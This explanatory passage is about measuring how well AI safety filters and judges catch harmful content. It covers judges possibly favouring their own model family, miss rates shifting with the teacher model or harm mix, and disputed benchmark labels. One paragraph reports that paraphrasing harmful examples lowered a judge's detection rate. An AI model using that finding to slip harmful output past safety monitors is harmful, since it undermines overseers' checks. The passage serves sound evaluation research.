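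The evidence that AI judges favour their own answers, or those of models in the same family, is mixed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that early measurements confused favouritism with real differences in quality, since a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models from their own families.

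In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a judge seems to have been stricter on text from a related model. The judge, a small Mistral model, caught about 97% of the harmful examples, far more than any other system. A modified Mistral model had written some of the examples, and after Waibl and colleagues had another model paraphrase them, the judge's detection rate fell to 94%. No other system's rate changed much. A miss rate measured on text from a related model can therefore understate the miss rate on text from other teacher models.

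### New teachers and disputed labels

Old benchmarks may no longer show which filters are better. Many of the models that Ovalle and colleagues tested had F1 scores above 95% on several public benchmarks, after the removal of items whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy. A filter's miss rate can also change with a new teacher, because the new teacher may produce a different mix of harm. At the 5% limit, Iris caught all 75 harmful answers about fraud but only 50 of the 58 about violence. If a teacher's harmful answers were mainly about violence, the miss rate would be about 14%, twice the overall figure. The test covered only English conversations, so it gives no miss rate for other languages or for records of AI agents using tools.

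Miss rates, like false-alarm rates, depend on who decides what is harmful. The AI judges that labelled Iris's training data agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of answers. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two AI judges assessed whether chatbots' replies in mental health conversations were harmful. They agreed on 41% to 62% of the replies, depending on which model had written them.

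Reflection had two AI models compare the original labels in public benchmarks with its own safety policy. Both models disputed about 16% of the labels, including a third of the "harmful" labels on answers. Shieldstral had a higher average F1 than Iris on answers in the full benchmarks (85.3% against 82.0%), but Iris scored higher when the disputed items were removed (93.3% against 90.4%).

Disputed labels limit how low a measured miss rate can go. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the answers that violate a developer's policy, but 10% of the answers labelled harmful in the test do not violate that policy. If the filter correctly accepts all of these mislabelled answers, its measured miss rate will be about 11%. Improving the filter could lower the measured rate by at most one percentage point. Any larger reduction would require relabelling the test or making the filter delete answers that the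 policy allows.
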